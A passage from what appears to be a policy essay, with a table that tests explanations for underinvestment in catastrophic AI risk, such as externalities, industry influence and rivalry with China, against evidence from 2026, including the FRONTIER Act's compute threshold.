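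These arguments are strongest against rules that apply to ordinary businesses and weaker against rules for the few companies that could cause a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, far more than a small company could afford. A country can spend too much on common harms and too little on the worst ones, as with counterterrorism.

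| Reason | What it predicts for AI | Evidence from 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalities | Laboratories protect themselves and leave shared research to others | Mostly true, but OpenAI paused without knowing its rivals' standards | Fits if laboratories bear part of the loss |
| Short horizons | Action comes only after harm | Most measures followed the July break-in, but the White House held back two models in June | Fits in part |
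| Scope insensitivity | Weak public demand | Strong demand for limits, mostly for local reasons | Does not fit in its simple form |
| Missing insurance | No outside price on the risk | New audits but no premiums | Fits, but the effect on spending is unknown |
| Uncounted fat tails | Analysts leave out the worst case | The main calculations begin with it | Does not fit |
| Disagreement about the odds | Budgets follow beliefs | Worried laboratories still devote most research to capability | Fits governments better than laboratories |
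| Too few people and projects | Money goes unspent | Large funders lack organizations, small ones reject credible applicants | Fits in part |
| Industry influence | Companies defeat popular rules | Industry money lost most close races, but some state bills failed | Fits laws better than budgets |
| Rivalry with China | The government avoids slowing its laboratories | It held back two models and approved chip sales to China | Weak fit |
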